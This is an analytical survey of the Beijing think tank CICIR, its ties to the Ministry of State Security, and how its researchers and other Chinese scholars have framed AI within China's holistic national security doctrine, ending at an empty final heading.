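# China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations on artificial intelligence and national security

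## The institute, the Ministry of State Security and China's concept of national security

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR, 中国现代国际关系研究院) is a research body in Beijing that studies foreign countries and world politics for the Chinese leadership. It has close ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency. Since the late 2010s several of its researchers, chiefly Li Zheng and Li Yan, have written about artificial intelligence (AI) as a national security issue. They work within an official doctrine, the "holistic national security concept" (总体国家安全观), which Xi Jinping set out in April 2014. It treats security as one system covering areas from the armed forces to the food supply.

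### Origins, size and journals

David Shambaugh, in *China's International Relations Think Tanks* (2002), traces CICIR to the Communist Party's wartime base at Yan'an, where Party intelligence officers gathered information on an American mission and the Soviet presence. A research section of the Party's International Liaison Department followed, and in 1965 it became a full institute. When the Cultural Revolution closed the other international relations institutes, CICIR apparently kept a core staff at work, who helped the leadership prepare for the visits of Kissinger and Nixon. In 1980 the authorities made it an "open" unit whose staff could meet foreigners. Shambaugh believes they did this so that it could collect intelligence more easily.

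CICIR's website gave 1980 as the year of its founding, according to *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011) by the Open Source Center, a US intelligence office that analysed public media. The Statesman's Yearbook's *China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations* (2018) gives 1965. The 1980 date leaves out the fifteen years when the institute's work was not visible to foreigners.

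Shambaugh counted more than 400 staff, including 150 senior fellows. By 2011 the website listed 380, in eleven research institutes, eight centres and two smaller divisions. CICIR's main journal is the Chinese-language monthly *Xiandai Guoji Guanxi* (现代国际关系), founded in 1981. Its English journal, *Contemporary International Relations*, began as a single-page pamphlet in 1990. Open Source Center analysts found that CICIR's own researchers wrote only 26 percent of the articles in the Chinese journal's issues from June 2009 to December 2010, while authors at leading universities and other think tanks wrote 36 percent. CICIR authors wrote over half of the articles in the English journal, but 43 percent of its articles were translations from other Chinese periodicals. An article in either journal may therefore not be the institute's work, let alone its position.

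In 2011 CICIR had no institute devoted to technology. Its Institute of Information and Social Development Studies followed information security and online public opinion, while its arms control specialists covered cyber security alongside terrorism and nuclear weapons. By 2024 CICIR had an Institute of Sci-Tech and Cyber Security Studies (科技与网络安全研究所), and Li Yan (李艳) published *人工智能与国家安全* ("Artificial Intelligence and National Security") under that affiliation that year.

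The journal's abstract record gives no job title for Li Yan. A Li Yan who directs CICIR's President's Office wrote columns on American politics in 2025 and 2026 for China-US Focus, an English-language commentary site. Different Chinese names can share that spelling, and nothing shows that the two are the same person, so the columns are not reliable evidence of the views or rank of the Li Yan who wrote about AI. Li Zheng's post and its dates remain unconfirmed.

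### The evidence for the ministry's role

In 2011 CICIR described itself as an institution that submits its results to "relevant government departments", takes on research for the government, publishes in academic journals and trains graduate students. It did not mention the Ministry of State Security. The Open Source Center observed that Chinese media also rarely mention the ministry in connection with CICIR. The one exception it noted was *Liaowang*, a magazine of the official Xinhua News Agency, which called CICIR "subordinate" to the ministry on 26 January 2009. This is probably the best evidence of the link, since a state publication had no obvious reason to invent it.

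The American profile is dated 25 August 2011. Steven Aftergood confirmed this date in *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* (2011) and added that the public could read such analyses only through unauthorized disclosures. Some accounts date the profile to 2009 because they confuse it with the 2009 *Liaowang* article.

The profile is less authoritative than its origin suggests, because the Center used only media sources and did not coordinate the text with other parts of the US government. It contains no acknowledged secret intelligence about CICIR. Much of the detail comes from two Hong Kong monthlies critical of Beijing, which disagree about CICIR's place in the ministry. *Cheng Ming* (1996 and 1997) called CICIR the ministry's "Eighth Bureau", its intelligence research arm. *Chien Shao* (2006) accepted that CICIR did research for the ministry but held that the number belonged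 to an older Party organ, the Central Investigation Department, which became part of the new ministry in 1983. The Center warned that *Cheng Ming* tended to sensationalize, but the Washington Times (2011), which broke the story of the profile, still repeated the "Eighth Bureau" label. Later accounts refer to the Eleventh Bureau and cite Alex Joske's book *Spies and Lies* (2022).

Shambaugh is more useful on CICIR's funding and chain of command. In his account, the institute came under the ministry's administrative and financial authority in 1982 (*Chien Shao* dates the ministry's creation to 1983) and returned to the Party's Central Committee in 1999. He says the ministry kept paying "most of the bills" after that, while the institute's principal customer was the Foreign Affairs Leading Group, the Party's top body for foreign policy. He therefore called CICIR a "Soviet-style intelligence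 organ", a phrase that the Open Source Center quoted and others have since credited to the Center. Shambaugh gives no reference for the funding. He drew on long personal dealings with these institutes, and his description is now more than two decades old.

Officials' careers also provide limited evidence of a link between CICIR and the ministry. Geng Huichang, minister from 2007, had been CICIR's president from 1990 to 1993, according to Hong Kong press reports. The Center found no other senior officials who had worked in both places, but it found that nearly half of CICIR's leaders had studied or taught at Beijing's University of International Relations. According to Shambaugh, Premier Zhou Enlai ordered the university's creation in 1964 to train intelligence personnel.

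The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, in its *Original Source* note on the journal, calls CICIR "a top think tank under the Ministry of State Security". There is strong evidence that CICIR is affiliated with the ministry, but only weak evidence for the bureau number and the present line of command. None of the evidence shows that the ministry commissions or clears any particular article on AI.

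### The holistic national security concept

Xi presented the concept on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a new Party body under Xi's own chairmanship. Fu Xiaoqiang (傅小强), in *总体国家安全观的理论建构、实践探索与世界意义* (2024), an article on the concept's theory, practice and significance for the world, quotes the central sentence. It gives each kind of security a place:

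- the security of the people is the purpose;
- political security is the root;
- economic security is the base;
- military, cultural and social security are the safeguards;
- the promotion of international security is the support.

Xi added five pairs of concerns that officials must attend to together: external and internal security, the security of territory and of citizens, traditional and non-traditional security, development and security, and China's own security and the common security of the world. In 2018 he added that China should "shape" its security as well as maintain it. Fu regards shaping security as the higher form of maintaining it. In 2019 the Party added science and technology to the safeguards.

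The framework includes a list of security fields. In 2014 there were eleven key ones, according to Xu Yiwen's (徐怡文) survey of research on technological security, *情报视角下的科技安全研究综述* (2024): political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, scientific and technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear security. The current official statement is a white paper issued in May 2025 by the State Council Information Office (国务院新闻办公室), the Chinese government's press arm. *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025) ("China's National Security in the New Era") lists twenty fields. The additions include finance, food, overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology, AI and data, and the list is explicitly open to more. Li Zheng's early analysis of AI also proceeds field by field.

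Fu and the Information Office both deny that such a long list makes everything a security matter, and both say that China seeks relative security. Fu relies on Article 2 of the National Security Law, which defines national security as a condition in which state power, sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, public welfare, sustainable development and other major interests are *relatively* free from danger and threats, together with the capacity to keep them so. The word "relatively" rules out a demand for zero risk, but it does little to limit the list because it does not determine which interests are "major".

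The white paper puts political security first. At its core is the security of state power and of the political system, which means above all the Communist Party's leadership and its hold on office. The Information Office argues that without political security, China would break apart, national rejuvenation would be impossible and nobody could guarantee the people's long-term interests. That argument would support any government able to hold the country together. It supports this government in particular only with the further premise, stated under another heading, that Party, people and state form a single community. The premise also explains how the people's security can be the purpose while the Party's security comes first. The white paper contains no procedure for cases in which the two diverge.

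Because of this ranking, officials are to plan security in every other field from the standpoint of political security. They are also to cut the channels by which a risk in one field spreads and becomes a political one, a process the Information Office calls "cross-infection". On this logic, a bank or software failure matters both for the damage it does and for its effect on the Party's standing. Ideological security, the part of political security that concerns which ideas prevail, covers Marxism's guiding role, control over public opinion and a "clean" internet. Fu adds that new internet technologies bring more factors that the authorities cannot control. Much of what CICIR's researchers later write about algorithms and generated text concerns ideological security.

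**Development and security** is the pair that has gained the most prominence since 2014. According to Fu, it began as one of five pairs, became a "major principle" of government at the 2017 Party congress, entered the guidelines for the 2021–2025 five-year plan, and was set apart from the other pairs at the 2022 congress as a principle for all policy. Fu acknowledges that the two are hard to reconcile, because development means change, competition and risk, whereas security requires stability and certainty. Fu cites Samuel Huntington's observation that modernity brings stability while the process of modernizing breeds disorder, and gives the Soviet Union as a warning example of a state that put security ahead of development.

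Official doctrine calls for a "dynamic balance" between development and security. The Information Office calls a lack of development the greatest insecurity, and also holds that high-quality development requires a high level of security. This is sensible enough as a general attitude, but it settles very few cases, because an official who wants to slow a new technology and a colleague who wants to speed it up can both quote the doctrine. Presumably the balancing stops where political security is at stake, since that has first place, though the Information Office does not say so explicitly.

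### AI among the emerging fields

The white paper has a short section on "emerging fields", which the Information Office calls a new frontier of national security. The office writes that innovation in these fields has moved faster than governance, creating problems of safety, social order and ethics that every country will face for a long time. It proposes early prevention, "agile" governance, and rules that vary with the type and level of risk.

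The government undertakes to build a system for supervising and assessing AI safety, giving equal weight to development and security, and to improve protection across personnel, technology, equipment and management. It sets no thresholds for AI and names no agency. The adjacent passage on data is much more concrete, citing a statute already in force and six mechanisms under it, including security review, export control and reciprocal countermeasures.

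Elsewhere, the white paper describes AI as a technology that China must develop early so that foreign suppliers cannot hold the country back, a "double-edged sword" that might reshape the global security order, a subject for forthcoming legislation, and a topic for diplomacy at the United Nations. The paper does not rank these roles, so researchers who write on AI under the concept have a fair amount of freedom in choosing which to emphasize.

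### Fu Xiaoqiang and the institute's part in the doctrine

Fu ran CICIR's counter-terrorism centre in 2011. When the article appeared in 2024, Fu was a vice-president of CICIR and deputy secretary-general of a research centre devoted to the concept (总体国家安全观研究中心). Fu was president of CICIR by 20 December 2025, when Ding Yazhi (丁雅栀) reported on Fu's remarks in *中国现代国际关系研究院院长傅小强* (2025) for the *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper.

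The research centre appears to be CICIR's own. According to accounts of its founding, CICIR set it up in April 2021, with Yuan Peng, then the institute's president, as secretary-general. Fu's author note is consistent with this, since it gives both posts and a single Beijing postcode, which is CICIR's. But a postcode covers many buildings, and Fu mentions the centre's creation in the article without saying which body houses it.

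Fu's article shows how the institute organises and illustrates the doctrine. It puts a decade of speeches and resolutions in order, condenses them into a scheme that cadres and students can remember ("one main line, five elements, five coordinations"), and supplies historical and foreign parallels. Some of these parallels are very broad. Fu attributes the fall of the Qin dynasty to neglect of the people's security, the Han to neglect of economic security, the Tang to neglect of political security and the Song to neglect of military security. Historians would not accept a single cause for each dynasty's fall, and Fu does not argue for these explanations but uses them to illustrate a conclusion the Party had already reached. The authorities Fu cites include Yuan Peng and the research centre itself.

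Fu's article lists the same twenty fields, including AI, in the same order as the white paper published fourteen months later. CICIR may have drafted the official list, but the match would be explained equally well if both texts copied an earlier Party document.

### How to read a signed article

Shambaugh wrote that China has no independent think tanks on international relations, with one possible exception, but he warned against dismissing these institutes as "purveyors of propaganda". Their staff have several roles, and one person may fill all of them in the same month. They do serious research and explain policy. When they meet foreigners, they sometimes carry messages that officials cannot send through formal channels, or test reactions to an idea.

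The case for reading Chinese think tanks' journals as a guide to policy rests on examples such as China's defence white paper of 2000. Many analysts found its criticism of the United States surprisingly harsh, but Shambaugh points out that civilian and military journals had previewed the specifics over the preceding year. However, this example was picked after the event, and measuring how often the journals preview policy would also require counting the articles from those years that previewed none. Shambaugh himself calls the influence of think tanks difficult to measure. CICIR also has internal and classified channels to its government readers, so its published articles may differ from its advice.

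A text's form is only a limited guide to its purpose. Fu's article has footnotes throughout and a note thanking an academic journal's anonymous reviewers, but it mainly explains policy. Judging by its abstract, Li Yan's 2024 article is closer to scholarship, since it starts from a gap in existing research and proposes a framework to fill it. English-language columns are written for foreign readers, which makes it more likely that they are meant as messages to foreigners but does not prove it. American diplomats faced the same difficulty. In leaked embassy cables, they often quoted CICIR's experts as "academics", and only some of the cables mentioned the ministry.

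Publication alone does not show whether a researcher is arguing a case, explaining a decision or addressing Washington. Better evidence usually has to come from outside the article, such as a later regulation with the same wording, a record of who commissioned the work, or the signature of a serving official, as with the essay on AI by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security.

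## 2017 to 2022: AI mapped onto each field of national security

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which called AI a new focus of international competition and promised to move it quickly into defence. Qiao-Franco and van Beek, in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (2025), describe the plan as mostly a wish list, with broad goals and vague language. The great powers' armed forces already had their own plans for AI, and in September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018, according to *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That month the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, discussed AI and the changing form of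 war for the first time, as Yang Tiehu (杨铁虎) reported for the news site Huanqiu in *专家:人工智能造就全新作战模式* (2018).

Li Zheng's article on AI and the holistic national security concept is probably the central CICIR text of these years, but its title, journal, date and contents are unconfirmed, as is whether it covers each field of security in turn. Li's columns on China-US Focus, which lists Li in an assistant research post at CICIR, date from 2023 to 2026, too late to be used in its place. That leaves one article with a CICIR co-author, and AI is a small part of it. The broader Chinese work on AI, the economy, war and politics comes from universities and engineers, so it is evidence of the debate around CICIR rather than of CICIR's own view.

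### A military revolution with AI in fifth place

Feng Yujun (冯玉军) and Chen Yu (陈宇) wrote *大国竞逐新军事革命与国际安全体系的未来* ("The Great Powers' Race for a New Military Revolution and the Future of the International Security System"). Feng was a vice-dean of the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, and Chen was an assistant research fellow at CICIR who studied Russian diplomacy. The journal and issue are unconfirmed. The latest event in the text is the American ultimatum to Russia over a missile treaty, issued on 4 December 2018, so Feng and Chen finished it on or after that date.

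They describe competition in five areas: nuclear weapons, missile defence, hypersonic weapons, cyber war and, last, AI. They give speeds, ranges and test dates for missiles, but mostly list programmes for AI. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began "Deep Green" in 2007 to build an intelligent command system. The Pentagon's 2014 "Third Offset Strategy" relied on autonomous weapons, robots and new missiles to counter the threats of the coming decades. American drones already outnumbered crewed warplanes, and engineers had built one that could find and destroy a target by itself. Russia had learned from the poor state of its unmanned equipment in the 2008 war with Georgia, and had used combat robots in Syria. They also quote China's 2017 plan, which promised AI support for command decisions, war-gaming and equipment. They don't explain how a learning system would change a battle, or how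 it might fail in one.

Feng and Chen give only one example of AI in intelligence work. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who designed the offset strategy, set up a team to study how AI could help hunt terrorists and locate North Korea's mobile missile launchers. They move straight on to other countries, though this example is probably the most important part of their AI passage, because a state that puts its missiles on trucks is relying on its enemy not to find them.

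The article's main claim is that the new military revolution is speeding the collapse of arms control. The authors go through four treaties:

- The United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and planned to go from 44 ground-based interceptors to more than 100.
- New START, which capped American and Russian strategic warheads, was due to expire in 2021, and Trump had turned down Putin's request to extend it.
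- Washington had announced that it would quit the INF Treaty, the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty had not prevented India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons.

Very little of this has to do with AI. In the INF dispute, Washington complained about a Russian cruise missile, and Moscow about American target missiles and launchers in Romania. The closest issue to AI was Moscow's argument that armed drones such as the Reaper should count as ground-launched cruise missiles. The causal claim is reasonably sound for missile defence and hypersonic weapons, which are meant to get round an opponent's deterrent, but for AI it was a guess about the future.

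Feng and Chen call the United States the main driver of this arms race and cite its military budget, which rose from $692 billion in 2018 to $717 billion in 2019. They also count China among the competitors, citing a 110 percent rise in its military spending over ten years and a hypersonic glider that American media reported had passed seven tests. They observe that most AI results come from internet giants, and they expect such companies to gain influence over military policy and perhaps even armed force of their own.

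The article proposes binding treaties with strong enforcement for both old and new weapons. It cites the Washington naval agreement and the Kellogg-Briand Pact, interwar treaties that were too general and too weak to prevent a second world war. It doesn't reconcile this proposal with a forecast it cites without disputing it, that governments will not agree on real limits for autonomous weapons in the foreseeable future and will get non-binding norms at best. Nor does it deal with verification, which is where a treaty on software differs most from a treaty on missiles. Inspectors can count launchers, but according to the CNAS report, a scholar from a Chinese military think tank who privately favoured something like arms control for AI said that AI is cheap, spreads easily and "cannot be monitored easily".

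Feng and Chen's advice to China is more pointed than their section on AI. They want Beijing to keep becoming more open about its strategy, spending and weapons. Their model is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, under which the Cold War blocs gave notice of major exercises and exchanged military information. They consider some Western doubts about Chinese transparency groundless but worth answering, since a misjudgment between great powers could be catastrophic. They reject an alliance with Russia in unusually blunt terms, writing that Russia's diplomatic history shows it is not a dependable ally, that its power is declining, and that an alliance would push the world back into two hostile camps. They argue that China should defend its core interests and take on more international responsibility while Washington and Moscow take on less.

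The article cites China's "new security concept" (新安全观), a diplomatic formula from the 1990s about common and cooperative security, as the doctrine behind all this. It doesn't mention the holistic national security concept. So the only confirmed text from these years with a CICIR author treats AI as a problem between states and doesn't discuss ideology, social order or the Party's hold on power.

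### Nuclear deterrence

Yang Tiehu reported that Yang Yi (杨翊) of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association said at the Xiangshan Forum that AI would redefine global strategic stability. Jia Zifang (贾子方) of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong (王栋) of Peking University disagreed in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020). According to their abstract, AI makes individual units more capable and unmanned units cheaper, and lets forces fight as decentralised networks that survive losses better. It also speeds up the "Boyd cycle", in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts, giving the faster side the advantage. They conclude that great powers will be better able to deter conventional attack, while nuclear deterrence will stay the same and a fragile balance will become easier to keep.

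Huang Zhong (黄忠), of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, reached a similar conclusion about the nuclear balance in *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* (AI and the next ten years of international relations, 2019). Huang argues that better guidance hardly matters for a nuclear weapon, because a miss of a thousand metres does as much harm as a direct hit. Huang adds that the victim would still have time to retaliate, and that a large nuclear war would ruin the climate for the attacker too. But Huang expects AI to encourage weak states to seek nuclear weapons, as the only deterrent that still works against a technically superior enemy.

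The point about accuracy holds for cities but not for hardened missile silos, which may well still be usable after a thousand-metre miss. It also ignores the problem of finding targets such as Robert Work's mobile launchers. If AI can pick truck-mounted missiles out of satellite images, an attacker might hope to destroy them before they fire. The same tools would improve conventional forces, so Jia and Wang's distinction between conventional and nuclear deterrence depends on nobody using those tools against nuclear forces. Fear of nuclear winter may still be enough to deter an attack, but it doesn't stop a government that doubts its missiles would survive from building more of them or planning to fire them sooner.

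### The economy, politics and propaganda

Huang's article is the fullest Chinese survey from these years of what AI might do outside the nuclear field. It does not use the holistic concept but covers many of the same subjects: growth, jobs, finance, war, government and propaganda.

On the economy, Huang repeats a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI will add at least 14 percent to world output by 2030, with China gaining the equivalent of 26.4 percent of its GDP and the poorer parts of Asia, Africa and Oceania 5.6 percent. Huang expects countries that depend on cheap labour to face ruin once machines undercut it. He also makes the Marxist argument that automation lets owners produce more while workers can afford less, which should contribute to a severe world crisis around 2027. Huang thinks AI will favour China and expects its socialist system to handle unemployment better than its rivals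 will, but calls institutional reform a huge challenge and warns against blind investment in AI.

Huang uses high-frequency trading as an example of both an economic and a political risk. Huang writes that it makes up half of daily business on American stock markets, and that a system can complete almost 100,000 trades in a tenth of a second. The economic risk is that financiers can use it to manipulate markets at home and abroad. In the section on politics, Huang says a fibre-optic line that saved three milliseconds between the Chicago futures market and the New York Stock Exchange took precedence over the largest railway project in the United States. Huang thinks financiers steered a public choice towards private profit, and that this could overturn a country's political structure if unchecked.

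A plain list of risks would put high-frequency trading only under finance, while the holistic concept's idea of "cross-infection" would extend the risk to politics. This approach can reveal a real connection, but it can also make any problem look like a threat to the state, because almost everything affects politics if you follow enough steps. In this case, the first step, treating high-frequency trading as AI, is doubtful. Huang says Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was not AI because it relied on fast calculation and did not learn. The same test would exclude a good deal of high-frequency trading.

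AI affects propaganda through automated accounts, or bots, which respond to events almost at once, write and spread messages in bulk, and tailor them to each reader's personality and politics. Huang cites an estimate that bots ran about 48 million Twitter accounts, or 15 percent of the total. The main example is Russian interference in the 2016 American election, where $100,000 of spending reached 150 million Facebook and Instagram users. Huang nonetheless expects Western countries to be the chief aggressors and weaker states to be the victims. Huang believes these states have almost no defence except cutting their networks off from the outside world.

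The article is less careful with its military evidence. To show that smart weapons can pick out a face and kill without supervision, Huang cites a video shown at the United Nations in 2017, but the film was a dramatisation by campaigners who wanted such weapons banned. Huang is also too trusting of AI in espionage, arguing that it suits long-term, important and even secret work because it is "absolutely loyal" to its user and cannot change sides for money. But Huang's own list of risks starts with hackers taking control of AI systems, which would then no longer be loyal to their users.

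Engineers came closer to the official scheme. In *人工智能赋能网络攻击的安全威胁及应对策略* (2021), Fang Binxing (方滨兴) and colleagues sorted the dangers of AI-assisted cyberattacks under political, economic, social and defence security. In the abstract, they name three new threats: automated, large-scale denial-of-service attacks, highly realistic social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and malware that picks its targets precisely. They expected later attacks to adapt to their surroundings, cooperate and evolve. They wanted China to build capabilities equal to an attacker's, share security data, and test its tools against live opponents. These proposals could be carried out, unlike those in most of the international relations articles.

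*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), by Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist at Lancaster University, offers another explanation for the emphasis on security. Zeng argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. If so, a long list of affected fields is useful because it gives more people a reason to join in. The argument fits a plan that depended on local money. According to the CNAS report, at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion) to AI. It is harder to test whether the argument explains what individual scholars wrote, since they may simply have been worried.

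### How the forecasts fared

Feng and Chen's arms-control forecasts were mostly accurate. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019. New START was extended for five years in February 2021, which they had thought doubtful, but it expired in February 2026. They were also right that governments would produce norms for military AI before they produced treaties. In *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021), Zhu Rongsheng (朱荣生), a researcher at Tsinghua University, listed three such documents from the last months of 2021, none of them a treaty: NATO's first AI strategy, the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, and a Chinese position paper on military uses. The Pentagon's spending on AI had risen from about $600 million in fiscal 2016 to $927 million in 2020. In 2023 Zhu and colleagues still concluded, in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理*, that no single proposal could prevail in the short term.

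China's conduct fell short of the leading role the two authors had urged. In April 2018 its government supported a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but CNAS found that China defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless. Chinese companies were by then selling armed drones with considerable autonomy. Zeng Yi, an executive at a large Chinese defence company, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. That was too early, at least if the term means weapons that choose their own targets. Drones were widespread on the battlefields of Ukraine by then, but human pilots flew most of them.

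The scholars paid too little attention to computer chips. Huang named chips as one of the three foundations of AI, alongside algorithms and data, and then predicted that Washington would compete for the lead in AI and look for a chance to wage financial war on China. But American pressure fell heavily on chips and the machines that make them. The scholars could have learned from 2015, when the United States stopped Intel and other companies from supplying high-end chips to Chinese supercomputing laboratories, as Qiao-Franco and van Beek recount. Xi did see the danger, and at the 2018 Politburo session he told officials to make sure that China held the core AI technologies in its own hands.

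The largest gap in these writings is general-purpose language models. Huang assumed that for ten years AI would beat people only at particular tasks. Three years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a single system that could write, translate and program. Feng and Chen's remarks about internet giants might have led a reader to expect that such a system would come from a private company, but nobody in this group had considered what would happen when ordinary citizens asked a machine political questions and it wrote the answers. Huang treated propaganda bots as foreign weapons, which a government could try to block at the border, but border controls would not stop a chatbot made by a Chinese company for Chinese users.

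Huang had an early example in Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in March 2016, which users taught to swear and make racist remarks within 24 hours. The article classifies Tay under technical faults and failures of cooperation between people and machines, and discusses propaganda separately. Chinese regulators connected AI to content control sooner than the scholars did. They issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on deepfakes in 2022. The deepfake rules require labels on synthetic material and also help maintain control over political content online. In 2024, Li Yan of CICIR still thought research lagged behind practice.

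## 2023 and 2024: generative AI and the question of how to secure it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Chinese security scholars soon had to think about chatbots that answer citizens' political questions. Jinghan Zeng returned to China's security politics in *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025). According to the abstract, ChatGPT's success caused alarm in China because the country might be losing ground to the United States and because such systems might endanger ideological security and the regime. The government responded with rules to keep order at home while it built up Chinese models.

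In *A Reshaped World?*, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong argue that chatbots pose an ideological danger because whoever sets their algorithms and content preferences gains "discursive power", and that this influence is harder to notice than earlier kinds. CSIS translated the article for its collection of Chinese texts. The article is not CICIR's work. Huang was a professor at the Central University for Nationalities, and Yao was a master's student at Huaqiao University.

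In *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024), Arcesati and Creemers review the translated texts. They report that Huang and Yao also fear leaks of government data, easier crime and mass unemployment, and expect generative AI to divide the world into haves and have-nots. Huang and Yao want China to found regional organisations for cooperation on large models and to share training data and technology with other countries. Creemers recognises a pattern common among experts close to the Chinese state, who describe a new technology, weigh its benefits and risks, and then advise the authorities. Li Yan of CICIR thought such work was incomplete.

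### Li Yan's two questions

Li Yan (2024) asks two questions in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* and names them in the subtitle, "From 'Sense of Security' to 'Securitization'". The abstract of the five-page article sets out the questions and the terms, but not the framework that Li Yan builds from them.

The question about the "sense of security" (安全感) is why and how AI bears on national security. Li Yan puts the term in quotation marks and uses it to mean an understanding of how a technology is connected to the state's safety, and someone who has this understanding may well feel less safe than before. This is an odd use, because in everyday Chinese the term means the feeling of being safe. Fu Xiaoqiang uses it in the everyday way when crediting the Party with a rise in people's sense of gain, happiness and security.

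The question about "securitization" (安全化) is the practical one of how a country can effectively maintain its national security in AI. Li Yan stresses designing and controlling the process, and says its final aim is to build capability, meaning the ability to act effectively in a particular field.

This emphasis has a basis in Chinese law, which defines national security partly as a capability. It also means that identifying AI's dangers is not enough, because a government with a complete list of them could still be unable to detect a fault, decide which agency should act, or stop the system. Fu lists the general mechanisms China has built since 2014, including intelligence coordination, risk assessment, security review, crisis control, consultation between ministries, and inspections that hold officials to account. Li Yan is presumably addressing how to make such mechanisms work for AI, since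 the aim stated in the abstract is to combine national security theory with the particular features of governing new technologies.

Li Yan thinks research still lacks an analytical framework that could guide action. Other Chinese work from the same year partly supports this. In *Challenge and Response of the Large Language Model to National Security*, Mo (2024) discusses data security, cultural security and social stability, then recommends following the holistic concept and speeding up innovation that China itself controls. This is a goal for industrial policy, and it would not help an official decide what to do about a dangerous model.

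At least one other framework did exist, in *Systemic Risk Governance for Artificial Intelligence Development* (2024). The paper argues that the common practice of sorting AI's risks by type cannot deal with public safety and national security together. Its framework, drawn from the holistic concept, treats each risk as a "node" in a connected system and has regulators look at the links between nodes. The abstract is very general and names no agency, test or procedure, so it is unclear whether anyone could use the framework.

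Li Yan published in 智能物联技术 ("Intelligent Internet-of-Things Technology"), a journal that belongs to the 52nd Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company. Its readers are probably more often engineers than diplomats. The next article in the issue, *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), concerns human extinction. Yao and Zhang, both of Fudan University, trace most present harms to systems whose goals deviate from what people intended, and they recommend technical safeguards as well as governance. Li Yan instead starts from what the state must be able to do, whatever the harm turns out to be.

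CICIR's Yang Mingjie also wrote about AI that year, in *从人工智能治理看总体国家安全观的理论贡献* (2024) ("The Theoretical Contribution of the Holistic National Security Concept, Seen from AI Governance"). The journal *World Economics and Politics* published it as one of six short contributions marking the concept's tenth anniversary. Judging by the title and the editor's note, Yang used AI to show the concept's value, rather than applying security theory to a problem in AI as Li Yan did.

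### The other meaning of securitization

Li Yan's word 安全化 is also the Chinese term for "securitization", a well-known concept in Western political science. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, the leading figures of the "Copenhagen School" of security studies, used it for political speech in which someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state or the nation. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The term applies whether the threat is real or invented.

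Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) use the term this way in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of twenty-five American "speech acts", to mean framing AI as a security issue that justifies exceptional political and regulatory treatment. In *Confrontation or Dialogue*, Du (2019) uses the same Chinese word as Li Yan for the same Western idea. Du, who taught at Taiwan's National Defense University, examined how American documents built up a threat around AI and how friendly states such as Germany, France and Japan reacted.

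Buzan and Wæver thought securitization was sometimes justified, because some threats call for emergency action. But it worried them, and Wæver in particular usually preferred to return issues to ordinary debate, where opponents can question both the danger and the remedy. Li Yan, by contrast, treats securitization as something a competent government should do more of and do better.

The two usages differ in timing as well as in approval. Li Yan's securitization begins once everybody agrees that AI is a security matter. Buzan and Wæver worried about an earlier step, when somebody persuades the audience that it is one, which falls under Li Yan's "sense of security". For Li Yan, that step means finding out how AI and national security are connected. Buzan and Wæver would ask who announced the connection, who believed it, and what the government could do afterwards that it could not do before.

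The English version of the abstract translates 安全化 as "security" in one sentence and "securitization" in another. A Western reader who saw only the title might expect a study of how China exaggerates threats. The abstract names no Western theorist, so it is unclear whether Li Yan meant to respond to the Copenhagen School or found the word useful.

If Beijing securitizes AI to mobilise society, as Zeng argued in 2021, then Li Yan's article, which explains to engineers why AI concerns national security, may itself securitize AI in a small way. That would not show that Li Yan intended this effect, and the connection the article describes between AI and national security could still be real.

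### Can any problem become a security problem?

The usual objection to the holistic concept is that its long list of fields, joined by "cross-infection", can turn any problem into a security problem. If a chatbot gives tenants bad legal advice, for example, the problem starts as a consumer complaint. It affects social stability if enough tenants lose their homes, and political security if they blame the government. Each step is possible, and the concept includes no rule for where an official should stop.

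Treating a fault as a security matter gives officials a reason to keep it secret, and users who complain may look like troublemakers. A ministry that treats bad legal advice as a threat to the state also has less time to deal with an attack on the power grid.

Fu tries to guard against overreach by calling the concept "comprehensive" without including everything (全面而非全部), but this gives officials no test to apply. Fu also writes, more usefully, that the importance and urgency of each field change with the security situation and with the state's growing capability. So a field can fall in priority as well as rise, which is close to what Wæver wanted.

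Li Yan's emphasis on capability could turn this into a practical rule. If a consumer regulator can already deal with faulty legal chatbots, the security agencies do not need to get involved. But this conclusion is not in the abstract, and the opposite argument is just as plausible. States rarely feel they have enough capability, and an agency with new powers tends to find new uses for them. The "node" framework would add to the problem, since few risks in a connected system are purely local.

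Judging by the abstract, Li Yan's account improves the discussion of how a government should act once it has decided that something threatens national security, but it does not answer the objection. An answer would need a way to keep cases from being treated as national security threats, such as a threshold of harm, an outside body with the power to refuse, or an expiry date for special measures.

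### Li Zheng on risks that arrive without warning

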